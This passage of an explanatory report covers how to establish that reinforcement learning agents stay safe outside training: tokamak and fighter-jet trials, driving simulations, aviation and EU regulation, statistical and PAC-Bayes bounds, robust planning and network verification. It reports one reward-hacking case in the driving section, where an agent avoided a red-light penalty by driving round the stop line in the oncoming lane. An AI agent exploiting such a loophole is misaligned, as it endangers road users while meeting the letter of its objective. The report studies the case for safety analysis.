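The agents controlled the plasma from the first discharge without further tuning. In the next discharge, the engineers extended the agent's time in control from half a second to three seconds and switched off the fast vertical controller partway through, with no loss of control. But this plasma received more heating than the one the engineers had based the agent's training on, and its outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Another agent, with training based on a plasma heated in short bursts at 2 megawatts,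 was used on one heated continuously at 7.5 megawatts. It kept control, but its errors were larger until the heating stopped. The team then changed how the simulator treated temperature and pressure, and the next agents kept errors in the plasma's shape within about 1.5 centimetres.

These results are encouraging because the agents became less precise outside their training conditions but did not lose control. However, the results come from a small number of discharges and from changes in heating that the engineers could explain.

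Military researchers have tested agents in real fighter jets. An AI agent flew the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, in practice dogfights while safety pilots on board held an on/off switch. Niles, in *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, counts 21 test flights in which the pilots never had to take over. If those flights were independent trials under the same conditions, a takeover rate as high as 13% would still be consistent with this record at 95% confidence.

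The same aircraft has since flown missile-evasion tests with an agent from the defence company Lockheed Martin. According to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, the agent trained by reinforcement learning in billions of simulated missions and flew within the aircraft's structural and aerodynamic limits. Test pilots could again disengage it (The Aviationist, 2026). In July 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that an AI agent had flown a more ordinary type of F-16 (DARPA, 2026). A test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back for the landing (Aerospace America).

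The driving example has so far been tested only in simulation. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, hope to put an agent in a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained it on a detailed map of the city's streets. It learned by self-play, in which one policy drives up to 32 vehicles at once and learns from their interactions. The researchers supplied the route and the exact positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, so the agent didn't have to interpret camera images. They also varied each vehicle's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, and did not give the agent these values. Agents trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a different simulator with more complex vehicle physics.

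With the variation, the better of two agents completed an average of 84% of each standard CARLA route but broke many traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of its red-light violations. About 84% of these happened because the two simulators define running a red light differently. In the other 16%, the car exploited a loophole from training by driving round the stop line on the wrong side of the road. In training, it lost reward for crossing the line on red, but the line covered only the lane into the junction.

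An earlier self-play system, Gigaflow, did much better on these routes. In its own simulator, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. But the other drivers were copies of the same policy. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play policies may behave in ways people can't predict and may fail to coordinate with them safely. Gigaflow's figure therefore can't be used to estimate its accident rate among human drivers.

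All these cases come from research trials or simulations, not routine use. In health care, Gazi and colleagues point to recent clinical trials that use reinforcement learning to decide when to send supportive messages to people's phones. A badly timed message may lead someone to delete the app, a much smaller harm than a wrong dose of insulin.

### What regulators and standards require

The car that drives round the stop line has sensors, a computer and a network that all work as built. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, which arise without a malfunction because the design falls short in some situation or because people misuse the vehicle in a foreseeable way. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers who follow it reduce the known hazards and search for unknown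 ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't have to prove that no unknown hazards are left.

Aviation guidance is more explicit about generalisation. As Aviation Today (2021) reported, EASA had by then already identified the main challenge as guaranteeing that a system trained on sample data would perform adequately on unseen operational data. The agency's answer is "learning assurance", which shifts much of the scrutiny from the program's code to its data and training. The second issue of EASA's guidance, from March 2024, asks applicants to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and then to check them on test data that played no part in training. A bound has the form

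P(G < ε) > 1 − δ,

where G is the generalisation gap, measured here in errors instead of reward. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the applicant would be claiming at least 99% confidence that the error rates in training and operation differ by less than two percentage points.

EASA gives one classical way to calculate such a bound:

G < √[(d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that models of this type could fit whatever the right answers were. For a model with d = 100,000, a million examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.55. A system that made no errors in training might still be wrong more than half the time in operation, so the bound is useless as an assurance. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples.

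EASA acknowledges that generalisation bounds for large models such as neural networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. In the meantime, it suggests calculating them from a large separate test set. It says applicants should also test the model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside its expected range, and on inputs chosen to make it fail. EASA does not yet accept systems that continue to learn in operation.

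Most of this guidance was written for systems that learn to classify or predict from a fixed set of data. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its decisions during one flight are not independent tests. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to automation with no person present, and invited comments until August. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's November 2025 proposal for formal rules covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later. A manufacturer seeking approval for a reinforcement learning agent now would have draft guidance but no settled rules.

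Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is broader and less precise. It requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article sets no maximum failure rate and requires no generalisation bound.

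These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish standards that show providers how to comply. What counts as "appropriate" in practice will largely depend on those standards.

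The Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft and cars to the laws that already govern them. EASA's November 2025 proposal is part of the effort to set those requirements for aviation. The Act exempts military systems and those that exist only for research, so it will not cover the fighter jets or an experimental tokamak even after its deadlines pass.

### Comparison with human performance

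A driving test lasts less than an hour and doesn't prove that the learner can cope with black ice. Society still licenses people on this limited evidence, so it may seem unfair to demand stronger evidence for an agent that drives at least as well.

Human performance is a sensible standard, because a system that causes fewer deaths than people do is an improvement even if it still causes some. But passing a driving test is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a person, because the examiner can assume so much about a human learner. The learner has spent many years finding out how children, dogs and wet roads behave, and doesn't want to die. Millions of similar people have passed similar tests, and their later records show roughly how well a pass predicts safe driving. An agent that learned from rewards in a simulator has no such background, and a short test might never include a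 junction where it could avoid the stop line by driving in the oncoming lane.

Someone also has to show that the agent drives as safely as people do. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a direct comparison of death rates would take hundreds of millions of test miles. Driverless taxi companies publish comparisons of less serious crashes, which are more frequent. These are much better evidence than a driving test because they come from real vehicles driving among people, but they cover only the places and weather in which the taxis have driven.

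The hypothetical figures below show why that matters. They give crashes per million trips.

| Driver | Clear weather | Snow | Average, 5% of trips in snow | Average, 25% of trips in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 50 | 12 | 20 |
| Agent | 5 | 100 | 9.75 | 28.75 |

The agent has about a fifth fewer crashes than people in a city where 5% of trips take place in snow, but over 40% more in a city where 25% do. Its behaviour in each kind of weather is the same in both cities. A claim that it is safer than people is therefore a claim about particular environments, and it needs the same kind of evidence as any other claim about generalisation.

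Cars that run the same policy also tend to share mistakes more than human drivers do. When one driver misreads an unusual junction, most others may still get it right, but every car with the same policy is likely to make the same mistake there, perhaps on the same day. Developers can correct all the cars with one update, which is an advantage over people, but only after they have discovered the mistake.

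Comparison with people can thus settle how safe an agent has to be, but we still need to find out whether it meets that standard.

### Evidence from gradual release

Developers can deploy a system gradually, starting with a few vehicles, easy conditions and a person ready to take over, then expanding as its record improves. The DIII-D team did something like this when it lengthened the agent's time in control from half a second to three seconds, and the fighter pilots did it by handling take-off and landing themselves. Gazi and colleagues recommend repeatedly deploying, analysing and redesigning systems whose surroundings keep changing.

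Gradual release is probably the best source of evidence about conditions that nobody thought to simulate, but it can still miss rare failures. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a first release of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of showing no failures. If the developers saw none and expanded to a million episodes, they should expect about 100 failures. Early releases also tend to take place in the easiest conditions, such as dry roads, so they reveal little about the harder ones that come later.

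If developers change the policy between stages, they can't simply combine the records from those stages, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. Each stage also exposes real people to risk, so somebody has to judge in advance how large the first stage can be, which requires some evidence gathered before any release.

Shadow operation, in which the system runs alongside the people in charge but controls nothing, can reduce the danger. EASA's draft third issue allows for this, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposal. Shadow operation suits a system that only makes predictions, because they can be compared with what happened, but it reveals less about an agent that acts. If the agent would have braked and the human driver swerved, the recording shows what followed the swerve, but not where braking would have led or how the agent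 would have handled the next few seconds.

### The cost of waiting

Demanding more evidence can also cause deaths by delaying deployment. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in some region, and a new system would cause 800. Each year of further testing then leads to 200 more deaths, which are just as real even though nobody can identify which people the system would have saved.

This calculation assumes that the figure of 800 is right. Suppose there is some probability p that the system has an undiscovered flaw and would cause 2,000 deaths instead. The expected number of deaths in the first year after release is

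800(1 − p) + 2,000p = 800 + 1,200p.

Immediate release saves lives on average only if p is below one in six. If p is 10%, release saves an expected 80 lives in that year, and waiting for certainty would be a mistake. If p is 20%, release results in an expected 40 more deaths. Both supporters and opponents of immediate release need to know p, and they can estimate it only from evidence about how the system behaves in conditions that are new to it.

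So the objection is a good argument against demanding proof of perfect safety, or tests that continue after the likely benefit clearly outweighs the risk. It is a poor reason to release a system whose failures nobody has looked for. It is also weaker where the alternative is already very safe, as in passenger aviation, because a new system there could prevent few deaths but might cause many.

EASA seems to accept part of the objection. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a proposed credit for "net safety benefit", under which a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for assurance requirements one level lower than usual. A dedicated EASA board would judge each case. The credit would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no system's requirements could drop below a fixed minimum. An applicant would first have to demonstrate the benefit, which takes evidence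 of how the system performs in operation.

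## Guarantees for new environments of the same kind

Guarantees are easiest to obtain for new environments that come from the same source as the test environments. Suppose a program generates ten-by-ten grids at random, and an agent trains on some, is tested on others and then works in still others. If the program draws every grid independently and never changes, developers can prove a limit on how often the agent will fail, even if they know nothing about the agent's network. EASA's suggestion that applicants calculate generalisation bounds from a large separate test set relies on this kind of proof.

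### Testing a finished policy

Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The developers finish training, fix the policy and run it in N held-out environments, meaning environments that played no part in training. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true cost ≤ observed cost + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

The true cost, here the agent's failure rate, is the average over the whole distribution of environments. For N = 1,000 test environments and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.048. So if the agent failed in 7% of them, the developers can be 99% confident that its true failure rate is at most 11.8%. If many teams ran such tests, no more than about one in a hundred would happen to draw environments so easy that the true failure rate was above their limit.

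The margin depends only on N and δ, so it is the same for a network with a billion parameters as for the memorised route "right, right, up". It shrinks slowly as N grows, and reducing it from 0.048 to 0.0048 takes 100,000 environments.

N is the number of environments, not episodes. A hundred episodes in each of ten layouts produce a thousand results but only ten independent draws from the distribution, so N = 10 and the margin is 0.48. Similarly, a year of daily records from ten patients still gives N = 10.

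The developers must also choose the policy before they see the test results. If they test 100 policies on the same environments and keep the best, its score will be partly luck. They can correct for this by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), which makes the limit hold for all 100 policies at once. The margin rises only from 0.048 to 0.068, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of policies.

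### Tests without a failure

A margin of several percentage points is too wide when failures must be very rare. If the agent never fails in the test, the developers can calculate a tighter limit. An agent with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ᴺ of completing N independent trials without a failure. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so after a perfect test the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For N = 1,000 the limit is 0.3%, whereas the general formula gives 3.9% at the same confidence.

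To show that its failure rate is below one in a million, an agent needs about three million trials without a failure. Many agents that meet this standard would not pass the test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in two million has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without failing, and one with a rate of one in ten million has a 26% chance of failing at least once. Developers can plan a test that allows for one failure, but it needs about 4.7 million trials.

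Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the number of miles a fleet must cover without a death, at 95% confidence, is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million.

Average human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

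If the fleet does cause deaths, estimating its death rate takes much longer. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of failures observed, and estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. At the death rate of human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years to drive. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish the cars' safety before release by test driving alone.

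The website Driverless Future objects that RAND counted deaths instead of fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes raises the required test distance from 275 million to 291 million miles at 95% confidence. Lowering the confidence level to 50% has a much larger effect, reducing the distance to 67 million miles.

These distances are now achievable. By the end of June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. But the mileage alone isn't enough for RAND's guarantee, which also requires that nobody dies in a crash involving the cars, the system stays the same throughout, and the miles are typical of those people drive. Waymo's cars drove these miles over several years in a few cities, while many American road deaths happen on rural roads.

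Waymo's comparison of injury-causing crashes is stronger evidence. The company reports 841 fewer crashes than it would expect from human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. By RAND's formula, 185 events are enough to estimate a rate to within about 14%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A faulty comparison with human drivers would be a more serious concern, because driving more miles would not correct it.

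### Software that must almost never fail

Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, complains that RAND's paper doesn't mention earlier aerospace work on the same problem. Part of that work was *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), in which two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a program would average ten billion hours between failures. Testing a single copy would take about 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years.

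One alternative that Butler and Finelli considered is to test a program, repair each fault found, and predict from the trend how reliable the program will become. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed faults. But a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

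The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program and found far more shared failures than would be expected if the failures were independent. Modest testing can't rule out rare shared failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no shared failure. The engineers might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

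The same objection applies to ensembles of neural networks. Networks that learn from the same environments probably have even more in common than programs written by separate teams. In CoinRun, for example, voting barely helped Kenton and colleagues' agents.

Fast simulation shortens some of these testing times. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with only one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second, although they considered such slow systems outside their subject. A program that recommends one insulin dose a day might be such a system. They also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive system, but a million simulated copies of the flight controller would produce the first failure in about 14 months on average. Such a test would support a guarantee only for conditions distributed as they are in the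 simulator.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly argues that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. A system may be far safer than any feasible test can show, so the case for trusting it has to include other evidence, such as an analysis of its design.

### Bounds from the training environments

A held-out test requires setting aside environments that could have helped train the agent. This matters little when a program can generate millions of grids, but it matters a lot when each environment is a patient or a physical object. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by also using the training environments as evidence of how the agent will perform in new ones. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability and up to a margin.

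But training selects a policy because it does well in those environments. This resembles keeping the best of 100 policies, but with vastly more candidates. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ policies. Replacing 100 with that number, with N = 1,000, would give a margin above 100, and any margin above 1 is useless because the cost can't exceed 1.

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of policies with a measure of how far training moved the agent. Before seeing any training environments, the developers choose a prior, P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies. Training produces another distribution, P, and the agent acts by drawing a policy from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

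true cost of P ≤ training cost of P + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

KL = Σ P(π) ln(P(π) / P₀(π)).

Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 50 policies. If training leaves those probabilities unchanged, KL is 0. If it spreads the probability evenly over the best five, KL is ln 10, or about 2.3. If it puts all the probability on one policy, KL is ln 50, or about 3.9.

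For N = 1,000, KL = 20 and δ = 0.01, the logarithmic term is about 8.75, so the margin is √(28.75/2,000), or about 0.12. A KL of 20 allows training to be quite selective. For instance, it could keep only the best policies, whose combined prior probability was one in 485 million. An agent that fails in 5% of its training environments would then fail in at most 17% of new ones, on average, with 99% confidence. The margin directly limits how much higher the failure rate can be in new environments than in training, which is the difference that matters for safety.

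The bound holds for any prior that the developers choose without looking at the training environments, even one that favours poor policies. Such a prior makes KL larger, because training has to move further from it to find good policies. Developers can also train the agent to minimise the whole right-hand side of the formula instead of the training cost alone. The agent then departs from the prior only when doing so lowers the training cost by more than it widens the margin.

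A sharper version of the bound helps most when failures are rare, as the rule of three does for held-out tests. With the same N, KL and δ, it lowers the failure limit from 12% to about 2.8% for an agent that never fails in training. Even if training also left the prior unchanged, the limit would still be about 0.9% with 1,000 environments, and lowering it to one in a million would take more than 13 million environments.

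### Robots with a guaranteed success rate

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, used these bounds to train robots. In one simulation, a wheeled robot drove at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. It measured the distance to obstacles in 20 directions and steered away from the nearer ones. They defined 50 policies that weighted these distances differently, gave each policy equal prior probability, and calculated the mixture of policies with the lowest bound. They then estimated the mixture's true success rate in 100,000 new environments.

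| Training environments | Guaranteed success (99% confidence) | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

More training environments hardly improved the robot's performance, since 100 were enough to find a good mixture of 50 simple policies. The extra environments did improve the guarantee, which came within 1.3 percentage points of the measured rate.

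When the researchers instead let training adjust ten numbers freely, the robot did slightly better but its guarantee was weaker. With 100 training environments, it succeeded in 92.5% of new ones, but the guaranteed rate was 77.6%. With more policies to choose from, training is more likely to pick one that does well in the training environments by chance, and the bound has to allow for this whether or not it happens.

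They also trained a neural network to choose where a simulated robot arm should grip an object, using 2,000 objects from a large database. The guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and the arm lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. An identical network trained only to reduce the training loss lifted about 78%. Penalising distance from the prior therefore seems to have improved generalisation as well as making a guarantee possible.

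But the 1,000 new objects are themselves a held-out test, and the simple formula for such tests guarantees a success rate of at least 77.2% at the same 99% confidence. This is better than the PAC-Bayes figure, although it requires 50% more objects. When developers can obtain a separate test set, it will often give them a stronger guarantee with much less mathematics.

The last experiment used a real drone weighing 75 grams. The researchers trained its policies in 1,000 simulated environments, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, then flew the drone among obstacles in a netted area. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This agrees with the guarantee but only weakly confirms it, since 18 successes would also be consistent with a true rate as low as 72% at 95% confidence. Strictly, the guarantee covers only environments from the simulator. The drone also had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking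 system calculated what one would have detected.

Majumdar and colleagues did not use standard reinforcement learning, but the bound doesn't depend on how training finds the distribution P. The bound does require the agent to draw its policy at random. The researchers acknowledge that developers of safety-critical systems may prefer a single fixed policy, which would need a different bound.

### Language models that learn from checked answers

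In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang used the same theory in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* to prove bounds for a much larger network, a language model with four billion parameters. Verifiable rewards can be checked by a program, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or by running tests on code. A bound is vacuous if it allows the model to be no better than chance, as earlier bounds for such models did.

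Their method measures how far training moved the model by the length of a file. The researchers start from a pretrained model and record only the changes that reinforcement learning made to it. The prior gives a change that takes C bits to describe a weight of roughly 2^(−C), the same preference for short descriptions that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. With rewards between 0 and 1, m training questions and n sampled answers to each, the bound is

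true accuracy ≥ observed accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

A language model also samples each piece of its answer at random, and the number of possible answers is enormous. Zhu and colleagues handle this by treating all the random numbers as drawn before the model begins. The question, the random numbers and the model's parameters then determine the answer, so the random numbers can count as part of the environment. The 1/√n term accounts for testing only n of these draws per question.

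The main practical problem is making C small. The researchers first trained a teacher with many adjustable parameters by ordinary reinforcement learning. A student with far fewer adjustable parameters then learned to imitate the teacher, with feedback on every piece of its own answers. Finally, they rounded each of the student's adjustable parameters to one of five values. On average, the student's changes compressed to a file 14,796 times smaller than the teacher's.

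Suppose the changes take 7,000 bits, which is less than a kilobyte. With 456,285 training questions, 64 answers to each and 95% confidence, the margin is about 8 percentage points. A file 14,796 times longer would make the margin about 120 times wider, which is far more than 100 percentage points, so the bound would rule nothing out.

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries, using 439,000 to 2.5 million training examples for each. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. At 95% confidence, its guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the original model. When the researchers trained the small set of parameters by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the guarantees were about 15% lower on average.

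A held-out test would again have given a tighter guarantee. With 4,096 held-out questions, which is less than 1% of the mathematics questions, the margin at 95% confidence is only 1.9 points. The compression bound is more useful as an explanation. A file of less than a kilobyte can't store the answers to hundreds of thousands of questions, so a large improvement from such a small change must come mostly from something that also works on new questions.

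The guarantee applies only if the questions in deployment come from the same distribution as those in training. In the database task, the model could send up to five queries and read the results before answering. The bound covers this interaction because a fixed database always returns the same result for the same query. The bound can also cover tools that respond at random, provided the randomness follows a fixed rule. Zhu and colleagues exclude environments that change between training and deployment, and live online services whose behaviour changes over time. Agents that browse the web or make purchases use such services, so the theory doesn't yet cover some of the most common uses of language-model agents.

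### What a limit on the average leaves open

All these bounds limit an average over environments, so they don't show how well the agent will do in any particular one. Suppose an agent that controls insulin pumps is guaranteed to fail on at most 5% of days, averaged over patients. It might fail every patient on one day in 20, or fail one patient in 20 every day. The guarantee holds in both cases, so a patient deciding whether to use the pump can't tell from it which one applies.

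Waymo's record may be an example. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million of the company's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the overall rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. But according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers in Austin, one of the four cities studied. The overall rate implies only about 64 Waymo crashes across all four cities, so Austin's figure may reflect just a few. Whether or not that difference is real, the four-city average would be poor evidence about Austin.

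Developers can obtain separate guarantees for groups they identify in advance. With 20 groups, 1,000 test environments in each and 99% confidence that all 20 limits hold, the margin for each group is about 0.062. That isn't much wider than the 0.048 margin for a single guarantee, but it takes 20,000 test environments instead of 1,000. Separate guarantees also don't help with a group that nobody thought to separate, such as patients with an unrecognised condition.

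The guarantee also covers only what the cost measures. Developers who care mainly about the lava can test again with a cost that counts only lava, but they can't derive a limit on any harm that the cost leaves out.

These guarantees assume that the distribution of environments stays the same. If an agent reached the coin in 98.3% of 10,000 new CoinRun levels, its developers could be 99% confident that its true success rate on levels from the same generator is above 96.7%. That guarantee would be correct even for an agent that only runs to the right. It would no longer apply if someone moved the coin, and a new guarantee would need some assumption about how far the levels can change.

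## Guarantees when deployment differs from training

No amount of training data can replace an assumption about how deployment will differ from training.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose an agent operates the valve on a chemical tank, and the pressure gauge never goes above 80 during training. A reading of 90 might mean the tank is about to burst, in which case the agent must open the valve. Or it might mean the tank has filled with toxic gas, in which case the agent must keep the valve shut. These two possible worlds are identical at every reading up to 80.

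The agent has the same experiences in either world, so training leads to the same policy. Suppose this policy opens the valve with probability p when the gauge shows 90. It fails with probability 1 − p if the tank is about to burst, and with probability p if the tank is full of gas. These probabilities add up to 1, so the policy fails at least half the time in one of the worlds. More training episodes or a larger network wouldn't help. This argument uses only two problems, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible problems.

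*Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves a similar result for networks that learn features from one dataset and use them on another. The original data doesn't constrain the right answers outside it, so if the features work well on one new dataset, it is possible to construct another on which they work badly.

A cautious designer could build a guard that permits an action only if it is acceptable in every world that fits the observations. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a study of when people can justifiably rely on AI systems, proves that no sound guard can be more permissive, and that adding possible worlds can only reduce what the guard permits. At a reading of 90, the guard would reject both valve positions, so the plant's designers would need either a way to keep the pressure below 80 or a reason to rule out one of the worlds.

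### Limiting the size of the shift

The simplest assumption is that the new distribution of environments is close to the old one. Total variation distance measures how close. For distributions P and Q over environments e, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(e) − Q(e)|,

which is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. If each environment has a cost between 0 and 1, moving a share of the probability can raise the average cost by no more than that share:

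expected cost under Q ≤ expected cost under P + TV(P, Q).

Suppose a delivery robot is guaranteed to fail at a rate of at most 0.05 at a site where 10% of floors are wet. It then moves to a site where 20% are wet and nothing else has changed. The distance between the two distributions of floor conditions is 0.10, so the limit rises to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

In this case the developers can do better, because they know what changed. If the robot fails in at most 5% of all episodes and 10% of floors are wet, it can fail on at most half of the wet floors. Doubling the share of wet floors raises the limit on its overall failure rate only to 10%. More generally, if no environment becomes more than k times as common, the expected cost can grow by at most a factor of k. But this rule doesn't cover environments that never occurred before.

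The distance bound is least useful where failures must be very rare. A failure limit of one in a million rises to about one in a thousand when the distance is only 0.001. Developers would have to know the distance almost as precisely as the failure rate they want to guarantee.

It is hard to see how developers could estimate the distance between the training and deployment distributions before deployment, when they have no sample of the new environments. Even with a sample, comparing frequencies can fail. Two sets of 10,000 ten-by-ten grids, drawn from the same 2⁹⁸ equally likely layouts, will almost certainly have no layout in common, so their observed frequencies will be at the maximum distance of 1 although the true distance is 0. If every real environment differs slightly from every simulated one, the true distance is 1, and a bound that depends on it is useless however good the simulator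 is.

Researchers have therefore developed measures that ignore differences irrelevant to the models in question. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents a bound of this type by Shai Ben-David and collaborators:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + discrepancy + λ.

The discrepancy reflects how well models of a given type can tell the old inputs from the new ones, and developers can estimate it without knowing the right answers for the new inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that a single model of that type can achieve across both sets of data. Estimating λ requires the right answers for the new inputs, which developers don't have.

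These guarantees can't omit λ. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes cases where the discrepancy is small and every input keeps the same right answer, but a learner still probably has an error above one half. A limited class of models may be unable to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs, even when the two don't overlap at all.

### Planning for the worst case

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning replaces the single model of the environment with a set of models, and looks for the policy with the best worst case over the set. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, start from a nominal model, such as a simulator. For every state and action, the true probabilities of the next state may differ from the nominal ones by a total variation distance of up to σ. The robust value of policy π in state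 s is

V_robust(π, s) = minimum over models P in the set of V(π, s, P).

Suppose a robot can run or walk across a warehouse. Running earns 1 if the floor grips and 0 if the robot slips, while walking earns 0.8 either way. In the simulator the robot slips 5% of the time, so running earns 0.95 on average. With σ = 0.2, the chance of slipping in deployment could be as high as 25%, and running would then average only 0.75, so the robust policy is to walk.

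Choosing to walk loses 0.15 per trip if the simulator was right and gains only 0.05 if the chance of slipping is really 25%. If these are the only two possibilities, walking is better on average only when the worst case is more than 75% likely. The case for caution is stronger when failure is more serious. If a slip earns −1, running earns 0.90 in the simulator and 0.50 in the worst case, so walking is better on average once the worst case is more than 25% likely.

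In longer tasks, the algorithm repeats this calculation at every step. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so its average value is 7.4. With σ = 0.2, the worst model moves 0.2 of the probability from the best state to the worst, which lowers the average to 5.4. The algorithm assigns this lower value to the action, then works backwards to earlier states.

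Treating each state and action separately keeps the calculation manageable, but it allows the worst case to occur in all of them at once. If each of 100 steps could have an extra 1% chance of ending in an accident, the worst-case chance of avoiding all of these accidents is 37%. The agent plans for this even if the real floor has only one slippery patch.

With finitely many states and a simulator that can start from any of them, Chi and colleagues report that learning a robust policy takes no more samples, in order of magnitude, than learning an ordinary one. For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.2, it takes roughly 20 times fewer. This advantage depends on how one measures the distance between training and deployment environments, and some other measures can make the robust problem much harder.

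All these samples come from the nominal model, so they can't show how large σ should be. The designer has to choose it, and the guarantee no longer holds if the real dynamics fall outside the set. With deep networks, training may also fail to find the best policy or the worst model. Packer and colleagues' mixed results with EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes it samples, show that training on bad cases doesn't ensure success in them.

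### Proofs about a network

Formal verification proves that a network has some property for every input in a stated range. The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds if the distribution of inputs changes within that range.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Its designers used a Markov decision process to calculate the best advice for each situation. An early version stored the results in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which engineers compressed into 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network uses the distance, angle, heading and speeds of the two aircraft to score five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

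*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to check whether these networks obey a given rule. Each network has 300 units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units are active, the network becomes a linear function, which is easy to check, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the rule and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to, which rules out most combinations without examining them.

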